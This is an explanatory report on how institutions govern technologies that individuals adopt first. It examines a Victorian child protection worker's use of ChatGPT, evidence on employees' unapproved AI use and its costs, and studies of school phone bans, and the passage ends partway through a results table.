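# Governing technologies that people adopt before their institutions decide

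## What changes when a technology reaches people before their institutions?

Schools, hospitals, firms and armed forces have usually decided which tools their people use by choosing what to buy. But the makers of some products offer them directly to individuals through an app store, a website or a free account (the consumer channel), and pupils, nurses, clerks and soldiers start using them for study or work before anyone in charge has decided whether to allow it. Instant messaging spread this way around 2000, and smartphones partly did so a few years later. Chatbots have since spread this way too, as have personal AI agents, which take actions such as sending email using access their users have given them.

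Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI had released free on the web in November 2022, to help draft a report for the Children's Court on whether a young child needed protection. The worker's employer, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, had no rule about such tools and did not block them. The report listed a doll among the child's "age-appropriate toys" as a point in the parents' favour, although an earlier passage recorded that the father had used the doll for sexual purposes. A manager approved the report. About a week later a legal officer noticed the odd language, and the department withdrew the report. The error did not change the outcome for the child. These facts come from *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, the Office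 of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC).

### The usual order of adoption

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *Power to the people* (2025) that new technologies usually spread from governments and armed forces to companies and then to individuals, as electricity, computers, flight, the internet and GPS did. At first, a new technology tends to be scarce and expensive, and people need special training to use it. Karpathy argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had reversed this path. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when he wrote. Anyone could use it free in a browser and write to it in their own language, while companies and governments were benefiting much less.

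Karpathy gave three reasons for the lag. A language model had passable knowledge of a great many fields. This helps individuals most, since they are expert in one field at best, while a company that already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts only gets somewhat better at what it could already do. Organisations also have to fit a new tool into old systems, security rules and privacy law, and an employee can lose their job over a single bad error. Habit, internal politics and the need to retrain people slow them further. He thought the reversal held because no amount of money could buy a much better model than the one everybody had, and that large organisations would pull ahead once it could.

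The point about shallow knowledge has become outdated fastest, since models have become far more capable since April 2025. The points about complexity and inertia have aged less because they concern organisations. Some apparent slowness is also an institution doing its job. A hospital that takes a year to approve a tool may be spending that time making sure patients' records are safe. Karpathy's essay claims both that individuals get the technology before institutions do and that they gain more from it. Only the first claim matters for governance, because a hospital whose nurses use chatbots without permission has the same problem whether or not the nurses gain more than the hospital does.

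Karpathy also called the situation unprecedented, but employees took up instant messaging in the same way some twenty years before chatbots. It began as an extra on home internet subscriptions. By 2004, 21% of American instant messaging users, or about 11 million adults, were messaging at work, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Use Instant Messaging* (2004). Internet News' *Enterprising the Instant Message* (2004) covered a survey of 78 corporations by the market research firm Radicati Group, in which 76% had deployed no messaging system of their own. About half of the employees used messaging, and only about half of those used a company system, which leaves roughly a quarter of all employees on the free public networks. The sample is small, and some firms may have approved the public networks.

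The smartphone is a mixed case, because it entered firms first as a business tool and the iPhone then came in through employees. More than two years after Apple launched the iPhone, the BlackBerry's maker held over 60% of the corporate market, according to an analyst cited in Elmer-DeWitt's *The iPhone dons a suit and tie* (2009). Elmer-DeWitt's *Top 10 reasons IT won’t support the iPhone* (2007) listed reasons for refusal from the research firm Forrester, which predicted in the same report that the phone would get into many companies anyway. In July 2010, 58% of IT departments offered no iPhone support, according to Elmer-DeWitt's *IT Survey* (2010). Six months earlier, Apple's Tim Cook had said that roughly 70% of the hundred largest American companies were testing or using it (Boulton, 2010). Both figures can be true, since Cook was speaking for the seller and about the very largest firms,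 and "testing" may mean a handful of phones.

Chatbots are not the first technology that people have adopted before their institutions did, and the earlier cases are evidence on how to respond. But the comparison is limited because chatbots are harder to block. An iPhone was of limited use at work until the IT department connected it to the company's mail, so the department could limit its use by refusing. A chatbot needs only a browser, and a worker whose office blocks the site can open it on a phone.

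### What an institution gives up when it does not buy the tool

When an institution has to buy a tool, it has a chance to refuse it. Before signing, someone can ask whether the tool is accurate enough for the job, where the data go, and which staff should have it. Institutions often do this badly, but a free account gives them no such chance. The Victorian department held three briefings on generative AI for its managers in May 2023 and expected them to pass the message on, but the worker could open the website without anyone's approval.

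The institution also loses the chance to negotiate a contract. A buyer can bargain over how long the supplier keeps data, whether it may train models on them, and who pays when something goes wrong. When someone uses a personal account, meaning one they hold with a consumer service outside the institution's view, the only agreement is between that person and the supplier. OVIC concluded that the department had lost control of case details typed into the free version of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI alone could decide what happened to them next.

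The lack of a usage record hampered the Victorian investigators most. ChatGPT users can scroll back through their old prompts and answers, but their employer sees only that a device visited the site. The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, and neither the department nor the regulator could check. OVIC had to decide on the balance of probabilities, and reasoned that someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed every name and put it back afterwards. Senior staff then read through 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling and oddly cheerful descriptions of families. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same document because poor casework was hard to distinguish from machine-written text.

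The last change is in the institution's power to withdraw the tool. An institution that holds the licence can cancel it. Without one, it can block websites on its own network and devices, but it has to update the block as new products appear. The regulator ordered the department to block fifteen named products for child protection staff and to scan regularly for new ones, both until 5 November 2026. The order did not cover AI features inside common search engines, and a block of this kind does not reach an employee's own phone.

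None of this reduces the institution's responsibility. OVIC found the department itself in serious breach of the state's privacy principles. American securities firms were in the same position two decades earlier. NASD, the industry's self-regulator, told them in *Notice to Members 03-33* (2003) that employees' preference for instant messaging did not change a firm's duty to keep records, although on many popular messaging services nobody could save or retrieve the messages.

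### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general form of this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and have an interest in keeping it. People and organisations have also arranged their work around it.

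Collingridge was thinking about whole technologies and societies. The dilemma is harsher for a single school or hospital because the early stage hardly exists. The product arrives finished, and only its supplier or the state could have shaped it beforehand. Habits then form quickly. The Victorian worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months, possibly longer, before anything went wrong. In the messaging survey, Radicati's analyst blamed the slow uptake of company systems partly on people who were used to the free ones and would not switch.

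Widespread early use ought to produce knowledge quickly, but an institution gets that knowledge only if it can see the use. When the Victorian department found from its logs that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 staff had visited ChatGPT in six months, its chief information officer wrote to all of them asking for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied. Hidden use therefore leaves an institution with the problems of both early and late adoption, because habits have set while the effects are still unknown.

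Collingridge also proposed remedies, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma and seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Among other things, he advised decision-makers to keep several options open, to prefer decisions they can correct later, and to manage entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to change. The Victorian order fits this advice fairly well. It ran for two years, required a report every six months on how well it was working, and let the department apply to lift parts of it if the tools or the department's safeguards improved.

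### Three responses, and where a rule can apply

Institutions have responded in three main ways. A ban is a rule against using a tool, with or without technical or physical enforcement. Under a permissive default, the institution supplies no tool and allows or tolerates use unless a specific rule forbids it. It may choose this position or, like the Victorian department in mid-2023, be in it without having chosen it. A sanctioned alternative is a tool that the institution supplies or approves so that people don't have to rely on a consumer one. All three were present among American securities firms in 2003. Many firms had banned instant messaging with customers because they could not supervise it. Others let employees use it because they thought chat was too informal for the usual rules. NASD rejected that view and told firms to use a platform that let them monitor, archive and retrieve messages,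 or to prohibit messaging with customers if they could not supervise it.

Institutions often combine these responses, for instance by blocking consumer chatbots and licensing an approved one. The test of such a combination is displacement, meaning how far the approved tool replaces unapproved use instead of adding to it. Unapproved use is any use for work or study that the institution has not authorised. Writers on business computing call it shadow IT for software in general and shadow AI for AI systems. It is hard to determine how common unapproved use is, and surveys disagree widely.

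Where a rule applies often matters as much as whether it forbids or allows the technology. A rule can cover a building, as when a school collects phones at the gate, but it then stops applying once people leave. An institution can instead configure its own devices and network, which covers office laptops but not personal phones. It can also regulate accounts by requiring staff to do any AI-assisted work while logged in through the institution, which restores the contract and the log for those who comply.

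A rule about data lets people choose their tools but restricts what they may enter into them. In October 2023, for example, the Victorian department told staff never to enter client or case information into public AI tools. OVIC thought the guidance broadly sound but inadequate for child protection, because the department couldn't tell whether anyone followed it. The regulator therefore required the department to block such tools on its network.

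Finally, a rule can apply to the assessed work, meaning the essay, exam or court report that will be used to judge someone or make a decision. A teacher can hold the exam in a supervised room, or an employer can require staff to declare AI help and take responsibility for every sentence. This is the only one of the five places where it doesn't matter which tool a person used or where they used it. It also takes the most effort, because someone has to examine the work or watch people do it.

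### What "worked" can mean

Arguments over bans often go wrong because the two sides measure different things. A drop in use is the easiest result to count and the easiest to misread. If visits to ChatGPT on office computers fall to zero after a block, staff may have stopped using it or may have switched to their phones. Most rules are meant to reduce harm, but serious harms are rare and institutions find out about only some of them. In Victoria, one case came to light because a lawyer noticed the writing.

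A response should also keep the benefits. The ten staff who answered the department's email described translation, explanations of unfamiliar material and help with writing, and a block removes those along with the dangerous uses. Another aim is to make use visible, which can conflict with reducing it because people who fear punishment hide what they do. Finally, a response should consider how its burdens are spread. A school ban least affects pupils who have a paid account and a private room at home. Suspicion also falls unevenly, since the Victorian reviewers counted "sophisticated language" among the signs of ChatGPT and some people write that way without it.

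### Difference-in-differences

Several of the best studies of these rules use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose, for example, that twenty schools ban phones in September, twenty similar schools do not, and all forty give the same test the year before and the year after.

| | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
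|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that banned phones | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Schools that did not | 62 | 65 | +3 |

The ban would appear to raise scores by 6 points if we looked only at the banning schools, and by 1 point if we compared the two groups only in the second year. The method subtracts the other schools' 3-point gain from the banning schools' 6-point gain and estimates an effect of 3 points. This removes anything that raised scores everywhere, such as an easier test, and any fixed gap between the groups, such as the 2 points by which the banning schools trailed at the start.

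The method assumes that without the ban, the banning schools would also have gained 3 points. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers, who call the assumption parallel trends, look for support in earlier years. If the banning schools had already been gaining a point a year more than the others, a better estimate of the ban's effect would be 2 points. If the head teachers who brought in the bans also brought in extra tutoring that autumn, the estimate would include the effects of both.

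The estimate also measures the effect of the ban as schools enforced it. A small estimate may mean that phones do little harm, or that pupils kept them in their bags and went on using them. If a study relies on pupils' reports of their own phone use, a ban can change their answers without changing their behaviour.

The method is also difficult to apply to chatbots, because it needs a group that the change did not affect, and ChatGPT became available to almost everyone with an internet connection in the same week. Researchers can compare institutions that banned it with institutions that did not, but measuring the effects of its arrival is much harder.

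## How common is unapproved AI use, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Perhaps a third of employees use AI for work in ways their employer has not approved. This estimate is rough because researchers and companies have published rates from 27% to 78%. The rates differ mostly because they counted different groups of people and worded the question differently.

### The largest survey

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked the 32,352 respondents who had jobs how often they "intentionally use AI tools" at work. The researchers counted 58% as regular users, which meant using AI at least once every few months. Only 31% used it every week or every day, and 27% never did.

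The researchers then asked the AI users, "How do you access AI tools used for work?" and let them choose more than one answer. Free public tools were used by 70%, tools from their employer by 42%, and public tools they paid for themselves by 18%. At least 12% must therefore have used both free tools and their employer's. Firms' records also include staff who keep a personal account alongside an approved tool.

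A third question was how often people had used AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Among AI users, 44% had done so, with 13% answering "rarely" and 31% "sometimes" or more often. Some 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

These answers are about two years old, and AI use has grown since. They also cover more than chatbots, because 45% of the AI users listed voice assistants such as Siri among their main tools for work.

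### Why published rates differ so much

More than a year later, Butler (2026) reported in *Shadow AI in government* that 34% of professionals in a Thomson Reuters survey admitted using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. Among government staff, the figure was 27%. Butler does not give the exact question or the number of respondents.

The 34% is about half the 70% who used free public tools in the larger survey, and wording accounts for most of the gap. Butler's figure is a share of all professionals, while the 70% is a share of people who already use AI. The highest figure, the much-repeated 78% for people who bring their own AI tools to work, also leaves out everyone who does not use AI. It comes from a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) summarises.

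The table restates each figure as a share of all staff. This assumes that Gillespie and colleagues put their questions about tools and policy to everyone except the 27% who never use AI at work.

| What people reported | Published rate | Whom it counts | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing their own AI tools (Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024) | 78% | Knowledge workers who use AI | About 59% |
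| Using free public tools (Gillespie and colleagues) | 70% | Employees who use AI | About 51% |
| Ever breaking policy (Gillespie and colleagues) | 44% | Employees who use AI | About 32% |
| Breaking policy "sometimes" or more often (Gillespie and colleagues) | 31% | Employees who use AI | About 23% |
| Using unsanctioned tools (Butler) | 34% | All professionals | 34% |

Counting the same people removes about half the gap between 70% and 34%. The rest arises because "free" and "publicly available" describe the tool, while "not sanctioned" describes the employer's decision, and many employers let staff use the free version of ChatGPT. The question about breaking policy is closer in meaning to Butler's, and the two results nearly agree, at 32% and 34%. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since the surveys covered different kinds of workers at different times.

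The lower rate of unapproved AI use among government staff may not mean they are more obedient than other professionals. In the larger survey, government was one of the three sectors with the lowest AI use at work, where 43% to 47% of people used it, compared with 58% overall. After adjusting for how often people used AI, Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between industries in careless or inappropriate use.

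Surveys also do not clearly distinguish between unapproved tools and banned ones. *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. That is hard to reconcile with the larger survey, in which only two in five employees knew of any policy on generative AI and about 6% said their organisation banned it. Either bans spread very quickly in eighteen months, or many people called a tool "banned" when nobody had ruled on it.

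A person can be counted as breaking AI policy even if their organisation has none. Gillespie and colleagues counted three behaviours as contravening policies: breaking a rule on AI, uploading company information to a public tool, and uploading copyrighted material. Among AI users in organisations without a policy, 33% had done at least one of these. The rate was 56% where a policy guided the use of generative AI and 67% where the organisation banned it.

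Gillespie and colleagues take the 67% as a sign that bans may not work, but the figure covers only people who use AI, so it leaves out everyone a ban stopped. Suppose that in a firm of 100 people with no rule, 60 use AI and 20 of those upload company data. If a ban cuts the number of users to 30, and 20 of them upload company data, the rate doubles from a third to two-thirds but the number of people uploading data stays the same. The causation could also run the other way, if firms ban chatbots after discovering a leak.

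The samples add some error. Gillespie and colleagues used commercial online survey panels and matched respondents to each country's population by age, gender and region. That matching doesn't correct for panel members being comfortable online and probably using AI more than the general population. Each country also supplied about a thousand people, so Estonia counts as much as India in the global average. Regular use at work was 72% in emerging economies and 49% in advanced ones, so a British or American employer should expect lower rates than the headline figure.

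Under-reporting, by contrast, would make the figures too low. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers still suspected that people played down behaviour that made them look bad. While 47% of AI users admitted to using AI in ways that others might consider inappropriate, 63% had seen or heard of someone else doing so. Embarrassment may explain part of that difference, but several people can also notice the same colleague's behaviour.

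Managers' guesses are even higher. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications networks between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the operators reported unapproved use, and one interviewee put it at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The remaining operator credited early and thorough blocking for the absence of such use. These are impressions from people who cannot see the use, so they are better evidence that the practice exists almost everywhere than of how many people do it.

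### What monitoring software picks up

Some companies run data-loss-prevention software, which monitors work devices for sensitive material leaving the company. Verizon, the American telecoms company, used records from such software in its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*.

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), misstated the report's main result when it announced that employees' use of unapproved "shadow AI" had tripled to 45%. In the report itself, as quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), the 45% are employees who regularly use AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not". A closer measure of unapproved use is the 67% of users who reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. If that share holds among the regular users, about 30% of employees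 regularly used AI at work through an account their employer did not control. This is close to the survey estimates, though it rests on a different kind of evidence.

The software also records what people send. Security Point Break (2026) reports that source code was the type of data employees most often submitted to outside AI models, followed by images and structured data such as tables. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of policy violations involving unauthorised AI. At the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers.

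Monitoring does not depend on anyone's honesty or memory, but it covers only the companies that install it and the devices they install it on. A nurse who photographs a chart with her own phone, or a clerk who retypes a letter into a chatbot at home, does not appear in these records. Canale and Soulis add that network monitoring misses laptops that are off the company's network and AI models that run entirely on the user's own machine. The software also cannot detect whether a manager approved the use, and a personal account on a work laptop may be a breach in one firm and normal practice in another.

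A survey can cover AI use on personal phones and conversations with managers, but its results are accurate only if respondents tell the truth and know the rules. The two methods miss different things, so an employer needs both to measure unapproved use in its own workforce. Surveys of clinicians have the same problems, and unapproved use in their work can put patients' records at risk.

### Who pays for the figures

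Many of the organisations that publish these figures sell products or services that the figures help to promote. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, accountants and government agencies, and Butler's article recommends vetted "fiduciary-grade tools". Microsoft sells an AI assistant to employers. Kiteworks (2026), which sells data-security software, concluded from Verizon's data that companies should provide "governed AI access" rather than ban AI. That may be right, but counts of accounts and uploads do not compare firms that ban AI with firms that supply it. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, paid for much of the Melbourne survey, although the university's researchers designed and ran it and published their questions and sample.

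A company's commercial interest tends to affect which questions it asks and which group its headline percentage is based on, though it does not in itself make the figure false. The safest check is to find the wording of the survey question before repeating the percentage.

### Who does it, why, and why they hide it

Senior staff use unapproved AI too. Interviewees at the Australian operators described it among field workers, developers, managers and administrators with special access to the computer systems. One had used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report. In the Melbourne survey, managers were more likely than other staff to use AI at work, and 70% of high earners who used it reported careless or inappropriate use, a broad category that also includes failing to check its output. High earners were also more likely than others to break policy.

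Among AI users under 35, 65% reported careless or inappropriate use, compared with half or fewer of older users. The rate was also higher among people with AI training (63%) than among those without it (46%), although trained people were more likely to check the AI's work. These differences remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for how often each group used AI, but they were small. Age accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Confident users may feel entitled to decide for themselves, or they may have formed their habits before any rules existed, as the researchers suggest.

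Evidence on motives is weaker than evidence on prevalence, because much of it comes from managers and advisers rather than users. Speed is the usual explanation. Butler points to slow approval of government software while consumer tools are available immediately, and argues that most staff are trying to cope with their workload. Canale and Soulis find the same cause in older research on unapproved software, where business units needed tools faster than the IT department could provide them. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also cite unclear guidance and gaps in what approved systems can do. Some of their interviewees described workplaces that tolerated experiments within broad limits, so curiosity may also be a motive.

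The answers of employees who use AI fit this account. In the Melbourne survey, most people whose organisations used AI reported gains in efficiency, and 48% of AI users worried about being left behind if they did not use it. Rules stop some people from using AI. Of the 27% who never used it at work, 14% (about 4% of all employees) said that their employer had not approved or allowed the tools, while 58% said they had no use for AI in their work.

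Concealment is more common than admitted rule-breaking. In the same survey, 61% of AI users had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55% had presented its output as their own. Only 44% admitted to breaking policy, so many people must hide use that they don't think breaks any rule, and fear of punishment cannot be the whole explanation. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's survey, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, which suggests they worry about how colleagues would judge them or their work. Uncertainty about the rules must also add to concealment, since someone who doesn't know whether a tool is allowed takes a risk by asking. An employer that wants honest answers therefore has to make admitting to AI use safe for people's reputations, as well as dropping its ban.

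### IBM's $670,000

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of unapproved AI, or "shadow AI", comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM paid for the study and analysed the results. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of $670,000.

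In the same report, breaches that actually involved shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, only about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. They took 247 days to find and contain, against 241 for all breaches. The $200,000 figure compares kinds of breach, whereas the $670,000 figure compares kinds of organisation, whether or not unapproved AI played any part in the breach.

Neither is good evidence that unapproved AI caused the extra cost. Breaches cost far more in some settings than others, averaging $10.22 million in the United States and $7.42 million in health care, and IBM did not adjust the comparison for country, industry or size. Organisations with a lot of unapproved AI may simply be large, complicated and loosely run. IBM found similar gaps for other signs of this, with organisations that had highly complex security systems paying $740,000 more than those with simple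 ones. Many of the same organisations may appear in both comparisons.

IBM also examined thirty factors one at a time. Shadow AI was associated with about $200,000 in extra breach costs, compared with about $194,000 for the adoption of AI tools in general. If the harm came from the lack of approval, these two figures should be further apart. The comparison may also be skewed because investigators spend longer on expensive breaches and so find more unapproved tools.

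IBM acknowledges much of this in its notes on method. The sample was not statistical, so IBM could not calculate margins of error, and the researchers left out variables that might explain the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) examines the 2026 edition, in which 43% of breached organisations reported an incident involving shadow AI, up from 20%. The average cost of breaches involving shadow AI rose to $5.39 million, and the average for all breaches rose to $4.99 million. ComplexDiscovery points out that each year's study draws a different set of organisations, and that IBM sells the kinds of security product that its findings favour.

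Every organisation in these studies had already suffered a breach, so the data cannot show whether unapproved AI makes a breach more likely. An employer would need to know that before deciding how much to spend on preventing unapproved use.

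## Do school phone bans work?

Locking pupils' phones away for the day greatly reduces phone use at school, but so far it has barely changed test scores. The first year often brings more suspensions and, in some schools, unhappier pupils. School phone bans are probably the best-measured case of institutions restricting a consumer technology that people already had. Schools introduced their rules at different times and pupils sit standard tests most years, so researchers can compare changes across thousands of schools.

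### From tolerance to bans

At first, many schools let each teacher decide how to handle phones or asked pupils to keep them out of sight. Two Spanish regions banned phones in schools in 2015, according to a research review by The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, and France passed a national law in 2018. In 2023, Florida became the first US state to restrict phones in schools. Twenty-six states had bans or restrictions by October 2025, according to Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch*, and at least 40 had them by November 2026, according to Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*. More than half of the world's countries, including Brazil and South Korea, now have laws limiting pupils' access to phones.

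It is hard to tell from a law what happens in a given school. Many American states let schools design their own policies, and ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026) describes the result as a patchwork. In a Gallup survey from February 2026, 39% of middle and high school pupils said their school banned phones for the whole day. Another 48% could use them at lunch or between lessons, and 13% reported no formal restriction. About half could keep the phone in a bag or pocket as long as nobody saw it, and only 8% had to lock it in a pouch. In an earlier survey by the research organisation RAND, two-thirds of principals said their school had an all-day ban. The surveys covered different schools, but some of the gap may exist because pupils experience the rules differently from how principals wrote them.

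### How the largest study worked

The Gallup survey was part of a much larger project. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, studied the lockable fabric pouches that Yondr sells to schools. Pupils seal their phones in the pouches when they arrive, carry them all day, and unlock them with a magnetic device when they leave. The results below come from the May 2026 draft, which the researchers revised in September. The study has since passed peer review, according to NPR's *Does locking up a student's cellphone improve test scores?* (2026).

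Yondr gave the researchers sales records for 4,607 public schools, which showed when each school started using its pouches. The researchers combined these with phone location data, state test results, attendance and discipline records, and surveys of teachers and pupils. Yondr has an interest in the result, but charitable foundations paid for the work, and the researchers published their methods and choice of main outcomes before estimating any effects.

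The main analysis covers schools that adopted pouches in the school years ending in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The test-score sample has 1,777 schools with pouches and nearly 43,000 without. About 58% of the schools with pouches were urban, against 27% of the others, and their pupils had much lower scores to begin with. The researchers therefore gave more weight to comparison schools that resembled the adopters in size, location, poverty and racial make-up. This also brought the two groups' earlier test scores close together, even though the weights did not use those scores.

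They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the two groups. Because schools adopted pouches in different years, an ordinary regression would sometimes compare schools that had just bought pouches with schools that already had them. If the effect of pouches changes over time, the earlier adopters' outcomes are still changing too, and the estimate can be badly off. The researchers instead estimated the effect separately for each year's adopters, always against schools without pouches, and averaged the results. Test scores in the two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, which supports the comparison.

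The study measures the effect of locking phones up compared with milder rules. Judging by the teacher survey, about 62% of the schools that bought pouches had previously told pupils to keep phones out of sight, and 23% had no formal policy. Most comparison schools also had loose rules, and fewer than 5% switched to another strict method, such as collecting phones centrally, in any one year.

### Does a ban cut phone use?

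Teachers at schools that adopted phone pouches estimated that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%.

This figure may overstate the effect of pouches. Teachers estimated the "before" level from memory, after the rules had changed. The share who were satisfied with their school's phone policy rose from 26% to 75%, and people who like a new rule may remember the period before it as worse than it was. Teachers at schools without pouches also reported a fall, of 25 percentage points, presumably because many of those schools had tightened their rules too. Subtracting that from the 48-point fall at pouch schools leaves a 23-point advantage for pouches over whatever other schools were doing.

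The location data provide a check that does not depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Advan collects signals, or "pings", from about 35 million American phones when their apps request a location, which mostly happens while someone is using the phone. The researchers counted activity inside school buildings between 10 and 11 in the morning, when most pupils are in class, and subtracted weekend and night-time activity as background. Compared with similar schools, activity at pouch schools fell by about 16% in the year of adoption and by roughly a quarter two years later.

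A fall of a quarter in pings is far smaller than the teachers' estimate, but the pings also come from the phones of teachers, parents and other adults, whom the pouches do not affect, and a phone can send a signal from inside a pouch. Allcott and colleagues therefore treat the ping figure as a lower bound. The true fall in pupils' use is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two figures, but both suggest a large and lasting reduction.

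ABC News reports that some pupils get round the pouches by locking up a spare phone, or a phone-shaped rock, and keeping the real one. Rules that rely on pupils leaving phones in their backpacks seem even weaker. Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) found that teenagers' reported phone use at school rose during the 2025–26 school year, although nearly all schools had some kind of ban. The rise was smallest where the policy was strictest. A ban therefore cuts use if the school enforces it, and a physical lock makes that much easier.

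### What happens in the first year

In the first year, suspension rates at schools with phone pouches rose by about 16% relative to similar schools. A typical California school suspends about 3% of its pupils in a year, so the same increase there would bring the rate to about 3.5%. The effect shrank in the second year, and by the third the estimate was slightly below zero, though too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

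Part of the increase in suspensions may come directly from pupils breaking the new rule. Pupils without phones may also talk to each other more, and some of that leads to fights and disruption. The data cannot separate these explanations.

David Figlio and Umut Özek found a similar pattern in Florida, in the October 2025 study that Chalkbeat reported on. Suspensions rose in the first year of a district's phone ban, especially for Black boys, and mostly returned to normal in the second. White pupils' test scores rose more than Black pupils' did. Figlio and Özek could not establish why schools suspended Black pupils more often.

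Pupils' reported well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the year of adoption, but by the third year it was 0.16 above its starting level. Allcott and colleagues measured it with surveys that schools run through a company called Panorama, which ask pupils how often they feel happy, safe, worried or sad. A gain of one standard deviation would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to above 84% of their peers. Both the fall and the rise are big for this kind of research. In an earlier experiment, the well-being of adults who gave up Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

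Nobody has yet shown that pupils' well-being fell and then recovered in the same schools, although many reports describe the results that way. The fall came mainly from schools that adopted pouches in 2025, which the study could observe for only one year. The later improvement came from the schools that adopted them in 2023, where well-being had hardly changed in the first year. The 2023 schools may have been keener on pouches, in which case the schools that had a bad first year may not recover in the same way. The well-being data are also sparse, with about 3,400 yearly school records compared with about 200,000 for attendance.

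Other evidence suggests that bans have little effect on well-being. Most of the teenagers surveyed by Silver and colleagues said bans had made no difference to their happiness or stress, even in strict schools. Goodyear and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Regional Health Europe*, compared about 1,200 pupils at 30 English secondary schools, of which 20 restricted phones and 10 allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools used phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but there was no clear difference in total phone use or mental well-being. Pupils may make up the lost time at home. The study compared schools at a single point in time, so, unlike a difference-in-differences study, it cannot remove fixed differences between them.

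### Does less phone use improve learning?

On average, pouches had almost no effect on test scores. Allcott and colleagues estimated a change of −0.002 standard deviations over the first three years, and their data rule out a gain larger than about 0.008. By comparison, a teacher who is one standard deviation better than average raises a pupil's maths score by about 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers also found no improvement in attendance, in pupils' reported attention in class, or in how likely pupils thought they were to be bullied online.

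Pouches do not eliminate phone use, so a perfect ban might do more. The researchers estimated the possible gain by assuming that learning improves in proportion to the fall in use. If pouches cut use by 80%, as teachers' reports suggest, eliminating it would raise scores by at most 0.01 standard deviations. If pouches cut use by only 20%, the limit would be 0.04, which is still a modest gain.

Results differed by age group. Maths scores rose by about 0.024 standard deviations in high schools (roughly ages 14 to 18), while scores in middle schools (roughly ages 11 to 14) fell by about half as much. Phone activity dropped further in high schools, so middle schools may have had the burden of enforcing the rule with less benefit. The researchers also suggest that younger pupils have less self-control and find other ways to be disruptive, but they say both explanations are speculative.

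Six months later, Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research reached a more hopeful conclusion in another national study, *Strict Cell Phone Bans Restore 1–2 Weeks of Student Learning Each Year* (2026). It covered 3.3 million pupils at 4,600 schools, 844 of which used pouches. The team, which included researchers at Dartmouth College and the testing organisation NWEA, could follow individual pupils, while Allcott and colleagues had only school averages. Pupils in schools with pouches gained an extra 0.0087 standard deviations a year, which the researchers translated into one or two weeks of extra learning, or about half of what American pupils had been losing each year since 2013. The gains did not differ significantly between elementary, middle and high schools.

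The two studies disagree less than the headlines suggest. A first-year gain of 0.0087 is about the largest that Allcott and colleagues could not rule out. The studies differ mainly on whether the gains add up. If pupils gained 0.0087 every year and kept it, they would be about 0.026 ahead after three years, which would start to matter. The Harvard team found that the annual gains continued for at least three years. Allcott and colleagues' estimates fell slightly below zero in the second and third years, but the declines were not statistically significant. Thomas Dee, who co-wrote that study, told ABC News that he hoped the Harvard team was right but was not comfortable extrapolating from such small estimates.

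The Florida study falls between them. Figlio and Özek studied a large urban district that banned phones for the whole school day in 2023. Every school had the same rule, so they compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Scores rose by about 0.6 percentile points more in the heavy-use schools, but only in the second year. On the more important spring test, the difference was 1.1 points. About half of the improvement came from better attendance, but the national study did not find that attendance improved.

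The table puts the main results on one scale, counting 0.024 standard deviations as about 0.9 percentile points. A gain of one point would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

| Study | Comparison | Effect on scores, in percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, all schools | Pouches against mostly milder rules | About −0.1 (no clear effect) |
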